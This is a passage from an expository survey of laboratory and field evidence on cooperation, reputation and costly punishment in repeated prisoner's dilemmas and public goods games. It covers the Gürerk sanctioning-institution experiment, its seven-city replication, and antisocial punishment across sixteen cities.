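Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly. They varied whether participants could build a reputation and how likely participants thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. Participants' responses strongly supported the model.

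A reputation is worth nothing in the last round, so the model can't explain why some of Andreoni's players still gave then, or why some of Fehr and Gächter's still punished. The model also works only if somebody believes that unselfish players might exist, or at least thinks that others might believe it, and it is hard to see where that belief would come from in a population that had never contained unselfish players.

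### What people do when the end is random

Experimenters usually create a game with no known last round by using a random draw after each round to decide whether play continues. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on two-person prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with random endings and some played only once. Participants played several repeated games in a row, which let Dal Bó and Fréchette separate the effect of the horizon from that of experience.

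The table gives their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game, using the payoffs from a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least one third.

| | Continuation probability 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh repeated game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
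| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The same change in the continuation probability raises cooperation by only 13 percentage points among beginners, but by 61 points by the fifteenth game. Fewer than half of the participants played that many games, so the last row draws on a narrower set of experiments, but the effect was already growing in the earlier games.

This is good evidence that people learn to respond to the incentives that repeated-game theory describes. People also cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 percent cooperated when it could be, compared with 14 percent when it could not. But about half still defected in games where selfish players could have sustained cooperation.

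Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation depends on how risky it is. Someone who cooperates with a defector loses out in the first round, and the equilibrium threshold ignores that loss because it assumes both players cooperate. A game passes a stricter test if grim trigger is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow it or to always defect. When the game passed this test, 56 percent cooperated in the seventh game and 63 percent in the fifteenth, compared with 16 and 20 percent when it failed. Passing the test did not ensure that most people cooperated, and rates were high only in games that passed it by a wide margin.

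The risk is greater in a group, because grim trigger needs every member to follow it. With four players, an MPCR of 0.5 and a continuation probability of 5/6, contributing everything in the first round is worthwhile if the chance that all three others follow grim trigger is at least 10 percent. If they decide independently, each must be at least 46 percent likely to do so. With one partner instead of three, 10 percent would be enough.

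People's strategies also resemble those in the theory. Three simple ones (always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette had estimates. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. Chance events in one game also affected how participants started the next. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds rather than five, and 12 points more likely if their last partner had started by cooperating. Both a selfish player who updates beliefs about other people and a conditional cooperator would behave like this.

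Using robot partners can remove concern for others as a motive, as in the public goods experiments with computers. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports that some people who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots defected after cooperating, perhaps because they were trying to cheat just before the game ended. Others returned to cooperating after defecting, which is harder to explain by self-interest or norms. Cognitive differences between participants predicted how close they came to the best strategy.

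### Random endings in public goods games

The results for public goods games are weaker. In *An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (2017), Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues had participants play 15 games in groups of two or four, with new groups for each game. Some games lasted exactly five rounds. Others had a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round, which also gives five rounds on average. Overall cooperation did not differ consistently between the two types of game. As participants gained experience, though, contributions in the final round fell much more steeply in the games with a known end.

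*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* did find an overall difference. 180 students in fixed groups of four received five tokens a round, with an MPCR of 0.5. One treatment ended after six rounds and another after eleven. In the third, the experimenters threw a die after each round and stopped if it showed a six. With these payoffs, self-interest can sustain full contribution if the continuation probability is at least one third, and here it was 5/6.

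| Round | Tokens given, six rounds announced | Tokens given, eleven rounds announced | Tokens given, random ending | Groups left, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 8 | | 1.65 | 2.35 | 5 |
| 10 | | 1.05 | 2.69 | 4 |
| 11 | | 0.48 | 2.67 | 3 |

Groups with a random ending gave an average of 2.72 tokens over the whole game, compared with 2.07 in the other two treatments combined. Contributions without a known end did not decline towards zero. This is important evidence for the self-interest account, because learning that free riding pays should lower contributions whether or not players know which round is last. The late-round data come from only three to five groups. However, the groups that lasted longest had not been more generous than the others in the early rounds, so the result probably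 isn't due to generous groups happening to last longer.

Two other results fit the theory less well. Groups with a random ending kept contributing about half of their tokens, although giving everything was an equilibrium and would have earned them more. Players in those groups also did not react significantly to what their groupmates had given in the previous round, while players with a known last round did. A threat to stop contributing works only if people react to what others give. Contributions in the random-ending groups barely changed, so there may have been too little variation to detect a reaction, but the experiment does not show that such threats sustained contributions.

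The treatments also didn't differ significantly in the first five rounds. This is consistent with both selfish players who build reputations even when they know which round is last and conditional cooperators who start with the same expectations under every rule. The horizon's effect is clearest near the end, when some players would stop cooperating under both accounts.

### Norms that pick an equilibrium

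If repetition permits many outcomes, something else has to determine which one a group gets. The economist Ken Binmore argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) and other works that norms determine it. He sees everyday life as a repeated game with a vast number of equilibria, and thinks fairness norms evolved because they let people coordinate on one of them. Driving on the right is a simple example. Once others do it, it is in everyone's interest to do the same, even if they have no preference for that side. A norm of contributing your share would work similarly, except that group members also have to threaten to withdraw cooperation from those who don't contribute.

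Binmore thinks people acquire the norm as a habit rather than by working this out. When they enter a laboratory, they do what would be normal in whatever familiar situation the game resembles. In his account, people who contribute and punish among strangers are applying habits from long relationships to a game that will soon be over. If he is right, they should adapt to the game they are really playing once they have enough experience and enough money is at stake.

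The pooled prisoner's dilemma data fit this explanation rather well. If beginners bring their habits with them, they should pay little attention to the horizon at first and more as they learn, as happened between the first game and the fifteenth. The explanation also easily accommodates the restart effect, because announcing a fresh start could trigger people's habits for beginning a relationship.

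Punishment is harder for Binmore's theory to explain. Fehr and Gächter's players punished strangers until the last round, and spent more when the free rider's shortfall was larger. Binmore's supporters can answer that six or ten rounds are too few to unlearn a lifetime's habit. They may be right, but unless they say how much practice would be enough, most of the existing experiments can't count against the theory. A better test would be a long series of one-shot games, in which punishment should fade if it is a misplaced habit and continue if people want to hurt free riders and understand what punishing costs.

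Binmore's position also leaves room for motives other than self-interest. Someone who follows a sharing habit in a game played once is not maximising their own payoff there, and may sincerely feel that contributing is right. Binmore and the supporters of norm enforcement could describe an inexperienced player in almost the same way, but they disagree about whether the norm would survive if following it stopped benefiting the people who follow it in the long run.

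### Who pays to punish outside the laboratory?

Guala calls self-interested cooperation in repeated games weak reciprocity, to distinguish it from strong reciprocity. He accepts that people in laboratories will pay to punish free riders. He distinguishes a narrow reading of these experiments, that they measure a psychological tendency, from a wide reading, that the same kind of punishment sustains cooperation in real societies. He found no good evidence for the wide reading. He reports that anthropologists' accounts of small egalitarian societies don't show costly punishment enforcing cooperation. Historical studies typically find institutions that coordinate punishment, reduce the burden on punishers and lengthen the horizon of cooperation, all of which help weak reciprocity work.

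Defenders of strong reciprocity, among them Fehr and Gintis, replied that effective punishment should be rare because the threat alone deters people. Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round experiment shows that this can happen, since players seldom had to punish after the early rounds. Guala's side objected that this reasoning lets defenders count both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their theory. The objection is a good one when the only evidence is that field records lack cases of punishment. To support the reply, researchers would need to find out what happens when somebody breaks a rule.

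Some ethnographers have recorded such cases. Among the Turkana, East African herders without a central authority, men who act as cowards in combat or free ride in other ways may be beaten by members of their own age group. The community first discusses whether the accused did anything wrong. The Walbiri of Australia have appointed one person to carry out a punishment and others to protect that person from retaliation. The punishers are not always the people harmed, so self-defence does not fully explain why they punish. But both groups decide together and share the risk, which is closer to Guala's institutions than to an individual privately assigning punishment points. Punishing could still be dangerous, since among the Aranda, also in Australia, relatives of the punished person might kill in retaliation.

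Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm Enforcement in the City*, studied whether passengers in the main underground station in Athens would punish strangers for breaking norms. Actors openly littered or blocked the escalator by standing on the wrong side, and observers recorded whether anybody objected. Passengers had almost no chance of benefiting from a stranger's better behaviour later, but a minority still rebuked the actors. Passengers objected less often to littering than to blocking the escalator, although the rule against littering was better known.

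The experiment confirms that some people enforce norms at personal risk when they have nothing material to gain, which counts against a purely self-interested account of punishment. It gives the wide reading much less support. Blocking the escalator directly inconvenienced someone, so some of the rebukes may have been attempts to get past. A rebuke also costs its target no money, and a few rebukes a day may not be enough to keep a station clean.

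### Could paying to punish evolve?

A willingness to punish at a loss is hard to explain by evolution, since people who leave punishment to others do better. Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment*, proposed an explanation based on a difference between the loss from contributing and the loss from punishing.

In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, somebody who gives 20 tokens earns 12 less than they would by keeping them, however few free riders there are. The cost of punishing, by contrast, falls as free riding becomes rarer. If a punisher spends one token on each free rider in the group, the average cost is 1.5 tokens when half of all people free ride, but 0.03 when one in a hundred does. Where punishers are common, free riding doesn't pay and so stays rare, and second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, earn only slightly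 more than punishers.

Competition between groups can outweigh a tiny disadvantage within groups. In the model, people tend to copy those who earn more, and cooperative groups tend to replace uncooperative ones. Punishment allows cooperation to last in considerably larger groups. Without it, contributors lose so much to free riders in their own group that selection between groups can maintain cooperation only when groups are small.

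The result depends on conditions that may not have held in human prehistory. Guala lists the main ones for models of this type. Behaviour must be fairly uniform within groups and differ between them, and more cooperative groups must survive more often. Migration must be limited, because too much would make the groups alike. Punishers must also be common already, because a lone punisher in a group of free riders loses a lot and changes little.

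A 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles addresses that last difficulty. In it, people signal that they are willing to punish, and they act only if enough others are willing too. Punishing is then self-interested when punishers are rare, but may become altruistic once they are common. This brings the theory closer to the evidence from the Turkana and to Guala's point about coordination.

Punishment can stabilise bad rules just as well as good ones. If enough people punish anyone who departs from a custom, each person does better by following it, even when the custom harms the whole group. The evolutionary models therefore have the folk theorem's problem of multiple equilibria in a more severe form, and they rely on competition between groups to remove the harmful equilibria.

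## The Gürerk experiment: choosing a group that can punish

Groups can also compete for members in a laboratory if players can switch groups. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players choose at the start of every round whether to join a group that allowed punishment, a choice Fehr and Gächter had made for their players. Economists call this voting with one's feet, after Charles Tiebout's idea that people choose the community that best matches their preferences. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail and adds several follow-ups.

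### How a round works

The players were 84 students at the University of Erfurt in seven separate populations of 12. They knew that the game would last 30 rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. Every player chose between a sanctioning group and a sanction-free group, at no cost.
2. The players learned how many had joined each group. They each received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to their own group's pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.
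3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanction-free group simply kept them. Members of the sanctioning group saw what each of the others had given and could spend these tokens on them. A token spent on punishment took three from the target, and a token spent on reward gave the target one.
4. The screen listed the contributions, sanctions and earnings of everyone in both groups, without names and in a new random order. From round two on, players also saw the average results of all earlier rounds before choosing a group.

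A player who ended up alone in a group received 40 tokens and made no decisions. Without this rule, a lone player would have profited from contributing, getting back 1.6 tokens for every token given.

Self-interested players would spend nothing on sanctions in step 3, so they would contribute nothing in step 2. They would earn 40 tokens in either group, so they would be indifferent between the two. Backward induction extends this to all 30 rounds. The prediction therefore allows any split of the 12 players between the groups, but rules out contributions, punishments and rewards. If everyone in a group contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, each member earns 52 tokens.

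Selfish players are no longer indifferent between the two groups if they suspect that some other players are not selfish. They should prefer the sanction-free group as long as others contribute there, because they can profit from those contributions without risking punishment.

The return per token also depends on how many people join. In a group of n, the MPCR is 1.6/n, so someone who gives nothing while the others give everything gains 20 × (1 − 1.6/n) tokens.

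| Members | MPCR | Gain from free riding | Punishment tokens that cancel the gain | The same, per other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 16.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 0.13 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 0.5 |

Free riding becomes more tempting as a group grows, although full cooperation always pays each member 52. Each member also has to spend less to deter free riding in a larger group, if the others do their share of the punishing.

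### From one third of the players to nearly all

In the first round, 31 of the 84 players chose the sanctioning group. Fifteen of them gave at least 15 tokens, and 11 of those fifteen also punished low contributors. These 11 people, 13 percent of all players, began enforcing high contributions before there was any established practice to follow.

| | Sanctioning group | Sanction-free group |
|---|---|---|
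| Players choosing it, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Players choosing it, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Tokens given, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Tokens given, all rounds | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| Tokens given, last round | 19.4 | 0 |
| Earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Earnings of players giving 5 or less, first round | 30.2 | 49.7 |

At first, members of the sanctioning group punished each other so heavily that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Free riders in the sanction-free group earned the most. In round two their number grew, and their earnings fell because they had fewer contributors to exploit. From round five on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the sanction-free group. By round ten, members of the sanctioning group were contributing about 90 percent of their tokens.

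People changed their behaviour abruptly when they switched groups. Of those who joined the sanctioning group, 80 percent raised their contribution, and 27 percent went from giving nothing to giving everything. Of those who moved the other way, 71 percent cut their contribution, and 17 percent went from giving everything to giving nothing. A fixed taste for giving doesn't easily explain these jumps, and neither does confusion about the payoffs, because the rule for dividing the pool is the same in both groups.

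Self-interest explains why newcomers contributed, since free riding loses money in a group that punishes it. It explains less well why about 63 percent of players always punished someone immediately after joining, although they would have earned more by contributing and leaving the punishment to others.

Punishing could have been an investment if it raised later contributions enough to repay the punisher. Each punishment token a player received was associated with an increase of about 0.44 tokens in that player's next contribution. In a group of ten, that increase returns 0.07 tokens a round to the punisher, so it would have to last 14 rounds for the punisher to recover the token spent. In a group of four, it would have to last about six. A few early punishments might therefore have paid for themselves, but punishing in a large group near the end of the experiment could not.

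### Punishment without rewards, and rewards without punishment

Members of the sanctioning group in the 2006 experiment could both punish and reward each other, and they used five punishment tokens for every three reward tokens. Gürerk and the same two colleagues then tested punishment and reward separately.

With punishment only, the result was much the same. Fewer than a third of players chose the punishing group at first, but 88 of 96 were in it by the last round, and 87 of those gave all 20 tokens. Contributions usually drop in the last round, but here they did not. A selfish player has reason to contribute in the last round only if others will still punish then, so the players evidently expected punishment to continue to the end.

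With rewards only, 76 percent of players chose the rewarding group in round one, but average contributions there fell from 11.5 tokens in the first half of the game to 8.6 in the second. This happened even though each token spent on a reward now gave the recipient three, more than before. Players mostly rewarded people who had contributed at least as much as they had, so free riders felt little pressure to change. Players who received rewards also tended to contribute less in the next round. In addition, members have to keep paying for rewards, whereas a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone complies.

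The punishment-only version is a hard test for Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-aversion model. At this price, nobody in the model gains by punishing a free rider if two other contributors refuse to. A group of any size with one free rider can therefore sustain cooperation in the model only if at most one other member refuses to punish. With plausible preferences, Gürerk and his colleagues put the chance of this at about 20 percent for a group of four and below 1 percent for a group of eight or more. In the last five rounds, the punishing group had 11 members on average, and they contributed 98 percent of their tokens. In groups of three or more, about half of the members punished low contributors, regardless of group size. Adjusting the model's parameters did not make it fit these results, so these players must have had some other reason to punish.

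### The same experiment in seven cities

The original experiment used seven populations from one university, which is a small basis for a general claim. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people, using the same software and translations of the same instructions (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023).

| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Tokens given with sanctions, last round | Earnings with sanctions, last round | Earnings without, last round |
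|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

The main result replicated well, with five of the seven laboratories meeting every criterion the researchers had registered in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning group's advantage in earnings was not statistically significant, and in Oxford over a third of players were still in the sanction-free group at the end.

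The initial reluctance to join the sanctioning group did not replicate. More than half of the players chose it first in every city, so the avoidance of punishment in Erfurt may reflect those students more than people in general. In Valencia, nearly all players ended up in the sanctioning group but gave only about half of their tokens, so a group can attract most players without coming close to full cooperation.

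Lo Iacono and colleagues also report an average contribution of 3.2 tokens for the original sanction-free group in the last round, where Gürerk reports zero. They don't explain the difference, but it matters little because only six people were left in that group by then.

### Why did people move?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which replayed the game with language models, attributes human cooperation to a combination of social learning and norm enforcement. Social learning means changing one's behaviour by observing others, for example by copying whoever earns the most or conforming to what most people do. Players might also have moved to the sanctioning group without copying anyone, because they foresaw that it would pay better in the long run.

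Copying high earners fits the timing best. Free riding in the sanction-free group was the most profitable behaviour in round one, and it became more common in round two. Players moved to the sanctioning group once high contributors there were earning more. But a self-interested player who compared the two groups would have done the same without imitating anyone.

Some of the moves don't fit, however. In the punishment-only version, almost 40 percent of moves into the punishing group during the first half came when it had just paid its members less on average than the other group. Gürerk argues that foresight can't explain these moves either, because a player could have waited until the early punishment had died down. But some players may have noticed that high contributors in the punishing group were earning more than its average member, or may have wanted to try that group for a round.

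Conformity can't explain why players in Erfurt began to migrate, since most were in the sanction-free group and conformists would have stayed there. It better explains what players did once they joined the group that could punish. Gürerk takes the newcomers' immediate punishing as evidence that they adopted the local practice.

They may instead have wanted to punish free riders all along but couldn't in the sanction-free group. Most of Fehr and Gächter's players punished somebody even though they had no established practice to copy. Conformity would be the better explanation if newcomers punished more in groups where punishing was already common than in groups where it was rare.

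If the players who first chose the sanction-free group had fully anticipated how the game would go, they would have been deliberately leaving the cost of early punishment to others. Gürerk tested the simpler possibility that they didn't know what would happen. He gave new players a summary of the earlier punishment-only results before they started. These players were significantly less reluctant to join the punishing group, reached full cooperation sooner and spent less on punishment.

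Players therefore probably started slowly in part because they didn't know about the long-run gain. But the summary also listed how many people had joined each group, so it showed conformists which group the majority had chosen as well as giving forward-looking players a forecast. Leaving the membership numbers out of the summary would separate these two effects.

The replication offers another way to separate conformity from copying high earners. In all seven cities, more people started in the sanctioning group, but those in the sanction-free group earned more. In the early rounds, conformity would therefore have drawn players to the sanctioning group, and copying high earners would have drawn them to the sanction-free group. The data are public, so researchers could check which way the players moved.

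### Copying success and copying the majority

The two kinds of copying can have opposite effects on the same group. In the earlier example, three players give 20 tokens and earn 24 each, while a free rider earns 44. If everyone copies the highest earner, nobody gives anything in the next round and each player earns 20, whereas if everyone copies the majority, they all give 20 tokens and earn 32 each. But copying the majority would also preserve free riding if three of the four had given nothing.

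Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) found that information about other players' success lowered contributions, as the example suggests it would if people copy high earners. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (2020) addresses the same problem, that cooperation may never take hold if people imitate only selfish players. In its model, people also copy those with prestige, on the grounds that people care whether someone earned a high payoff by socially approved means.

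Copying high earners can have the opposite effect when players see more than one group. A free rider always earns more than the contributors in the same group if nobody punishes, but a contributor in a cooperative group can earn more than a free rider in a group where everybody free rides. In Gürerk's game, the contributor can earn 52 tokens while the free rider earns 40. A player who compares both groups and copies the best earner will then join the sanctioning group and contribute. Sigmund and colleagues (2010) modelled how institutions spread through this kind of imitation.

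Imitation of high earners still leaves second-order free riding, because within the sanctioning group the best earners are those who contribute and never punish. Gürerk draws on models of cultural evolution in which a little conformity makes up for this. A simple equation shows how. Let p be the share of contributors who punish, and d the number of tokens a contributor saves by not punishing. Let s measure how strongly people copy higher earners and κ how strongly they conform. The change in p from one round to the next is

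Δp = p(1 − p)[κ(2p − 1) − sd]

The term with κ is positive when more than half of contributors punish, and the term with d always works against punishing. Punishing therefore spreads only if p is above 1/2 + sd/(2κ). If κ is 0.1, s is 0.01 and not punishing saves 7 tokens, more than 85 percent of contributors must already be punishing. If not punishing saves 0.7 tokens, the threshold falls to 53.5 percent. In the last ten rounds of the 2006 experiment, punishers earned roughly 0.7 tokens, or 1.3 percent, less than contributors who didn't punish.

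The observed share of punishers does not fit this explanation well. During the last 20 rounds, about 42 percent of players both contributed at least 15 tokens and punished. With punishers in the minority, both terms in the equation are negative and punishing should have died out, but the share stayed fairly stable. That share may understate how many players were willing to punish, since few free riders were left. If it doesn't, something besides imitation kept people punishing, most likely the same anger or desire to retaliate that Fehr and his colleagues found among strangers.

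The earnings players can see therefore strongly influence what they learn from one another. In Gürerk's experiment, players saw everyone's earnings in both groups. If they had seen only their own group's earnings, those in the sanction-free group would have had no evidence that contributors in the other group were earning more. Those in the sanctioning group would still have seen that the members who never punished earned the most.

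## Sixteen cities and 360 versions of the game: where punishment helps and where it harms

Most of the experiments in which punishment worked well took place in Western Europe. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. In several cities, the chance to punish raised cooperation little or not at all, and players often spent tokens punishing people who had given as much as they had or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment.

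### One game in sixteen cities

The 1,120 players were undergraduates of similar age and class background. They stayed in groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The payoffs and the price of punishment were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, and nobody learned who had punished them.

The table shows average contributions over the ten rounds, with cities ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

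| | Tokens given without punishment | Tokens given with punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
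| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Students in St. Gallen and Muscat contributed almost the same amount without punishment, but very different amounts with it. Students in Nottingham contributed less than those in Riyadh without punishment, but more than twice as much with it. In Riyadh, Athens and Muscat, punishment must have left players poorer on average, because contributions didn't rise and each punishment cost both the punisher and the person punished tokens.

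The cities differed only slightly in how hard players punished free riders. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which was rare in Boston but as heavy as the punishment of free riders in some other cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. Someone who gives 20 tokens instead of none loses 12, and each punishment point received takes away three, so giving pays only if it spares the player more than four points. If free riders receive six points and full contributors three, free riders still come out three tokens ahead. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing each player who gave at least 11 fewer tokens than they did. Three players punishing at that rate would cost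 a free rider almost 25 tokens, while full contributors faced little punishment.

Herrmann and colleagues also compared 273 groups, controlling for first-round contributions. An extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed per player in the remaining rounds, or 1.3 fewer when comparing groups within the same city. An extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with only about half a token more. These are correlations, and a bad atmosphere in a group could cause both low contributions and antisocial punishment. But they suggest that punishing contributors reduces contributions more than punishing free riders increases them.

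### Why punish someone who contributed?

Revenge has the most direct support as an explanation of antisocial punishment. Free riders don't know who punished them, but they can guess it was a high contributor and punish high contributors in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found that players did more antisocial punishment after others had punished them. The effect was clear in seven cities and weaker or statistically insignificant in the other nine, so revenge probably isn't the whole explanation.

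In cities that later had more antisocial punishment, players tended to contribute less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had punished anyone, so revenge doesn't explain these lower contributions either. Players there may have expected others to treat them badly, or whatever made them cautious about contributing may also have made them more willing to punish.

Some players may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad, or distrust anyone who seems too generous. Others may want everybody to behave alike and punish anyone who stands out. If any of these were the main cause of antisocial punishment, the most generous players should receive the most of it. In most cities they received less than more moderate contributors did, which counts against all three explanations.

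That pattern is easier to explain if players were pushing moderate contributors to give more. Such punishment can count as antisocial under the definition, for example when two players each give only 5 tokens and one punishes the other. It could even be selfish, because with an MPCR of 0.4, a player who spends one token on punishment gets it back if the target contributes 2.5 more tokens in total over the remaining rounds.

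A competitive player might also punish anyone, because spending one token to remove three leaves the punisher better off relative to the target. In societies where people cooperate mainly within close networks, players may treat anonymous groupmates as outsiders and react badly when an outsider punishes them. Antisocial punishment was indeed higher in countries that score as more collectivist. Herrmann and colleagues ran no experiment that could separate these motives, and the main motive may differ between cities.

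### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues measured social norms independently of the game with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. They also used an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police, contract enforcement and the likelihood of crime. Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of cheating and where the rule of law was weaker. Players punished free riders harder in countries where people disapproved more strongly of cheating, but the rule of law had no significant effect on this kind of punishment.

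These results suggest that informal punishment works best where formal institutions also work well, contrary to the common idea that people punish each other to make up for weak courts and police. However, the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, each with one score for civic norms and one for the rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each group of four were independent evidence, but the hundreds of groups provide at most 15 independent observations for comparing countries.

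Many other national characteristics correlate with these two, so it is hard to say which of them matters. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, noting that six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on political rights and press freedom. China is an exception, since Chengdu's students engaged in less antisocial punishment than Zurich's.

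### Trouble for both accounts

People who care only about money shouldn't pay to punish a contributor, whose giving benefits them. Self-interest could still explain some of this punishment, because the groups were fixed. A free rider might punish likely punishers to deter them, or moderate contributors to make them give more. Either strategy could be profitable early in the ten-round game, but not in the last round. Self-interest also doesn't explain why selfish players in Boston hardly ever used strategies that were common in Muscat, when the rules and payoffs were identical.

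The norm enforcement account has the opposite difficulty. If people punish to uphold a rule of contributing, they should not punish those who follow it. Supporters could say that other societies have other rules, but this explains nothing unless they measure those rules separately. The survey begins to do this, though people who disapprove of tax evasion need not think that students should put tokens into a pool. Players in Minsk and Muscat also gave slightly more than players in Boston when nobody could punish, so they did not obviously lack a norm of contributing.

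Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits a group only when strong norms of cooperation accompany it. This is a more modest version of the norm enforcement account, in which the willingness to punish can help or harm cooperation. The link with the rule of law also fits Binmore's view that people bring habits from daily life into the laboratory, since someone used to retaliating personally may do the same in the game.

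### Four countries and a single round

Weber and colleagues removed most opportunities for revenge by running only one round with punishment. They first measured the contribution schedules of students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, then put the same students into new groups for the punishment round. Each token spent on punishment took two from the target. Based on the 16-city results, the researchers expected more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain.

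They found very little of it anywhere, though slightly more in the two English-speaking countries. Punishment of free riders was also similar in the two pairs of countries. Nobody could benefit from punishing, so these similarities support the idea that a taste for punishing free riders is widespread.

| | Tokens given without punishment | Tokens given with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.10 | 8.06 |
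| Britain | 7.88 | 10.39 |
| Morocco | 4.63 | 5.36 |
| Turkey | 5.65 | 5.47 |

Only the American and British students gave significantly more when others could punish them. Expectations explain part of this. Moroccan students expected less punishment for free riding than the others did, while American and British students expected more than they received. But Turkish students also expected free riders to be punished, and this expectation made no difference to what they gave.

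Istanbul is the most useful comparison, since both studies recruited students there. In the first study, students played ten rounds with the same groupmates and engaged in substantial antisocial punishment. In the second, they played a single round and engaged in almost none. This difference suggests that antisocial punishment comes from what groupmates have already done to each other or from what they hope to gain in later rounds, since players who simply liked hurting contributors should have done it in both games.

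This can't be the full explanation, because Russians did punish contributors in games played only once, in earlier experiments by Gächter and Herrmann that Weber and colleagues cite. Punishment was also less effective in the four-country study than in the 16-city one, which may have discouraged some players. An experiment in a city like Athens or Samara that varied only the number of rounds would be a much better test.

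### Sampling 360 versions of the game

Herrmann and colleagues had different groups of people play the same game. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) varied the game instead of the people. Its 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions in 360 versions of the game. A 2025 preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describes the method at length.

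The versions differed in 14 respects. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played up to 30 rounds, with an MPCR between 0.06 and 0.7. In some versions players could give any amount, and in others they had to give everything or nothing. Their tokens started either in their own account or in the pool, from which they could withdraw them. Some groups had a chat window. Some versions showed players each other's earnings, who had punished or rewarded whom, or how many rounds remained. The versions also differed in whether players could punish or reward each other, how much each cost, and how much it changed the recipient's earnings.

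Even with only two settings for each feature, there would be 16,384 combinations, too many to test. Earlier researchers had usually varied one feature and held the rest fixed, so they couldn't tell whether its effect depended on the others.

Alsobay and colleagues instead changed all 14 features at once. They chose 320 versions with a Sobol sequence, a method that spreads points over the range of possibilities more evenly than random draws would. The versions came in pairs that were identical except that players could punish in only one. A single pair of groups provides very little information, but each feature varied across the whole set, so every pair adds some information about all 14.

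For the second wave, they drew 20 new pairs at random, registered them in advance, and ran each version with 8 to 12 groups. They used this wave to test whether the patterns they had found in the first wave held in new games.

### How contributions can rise while payoffs fall

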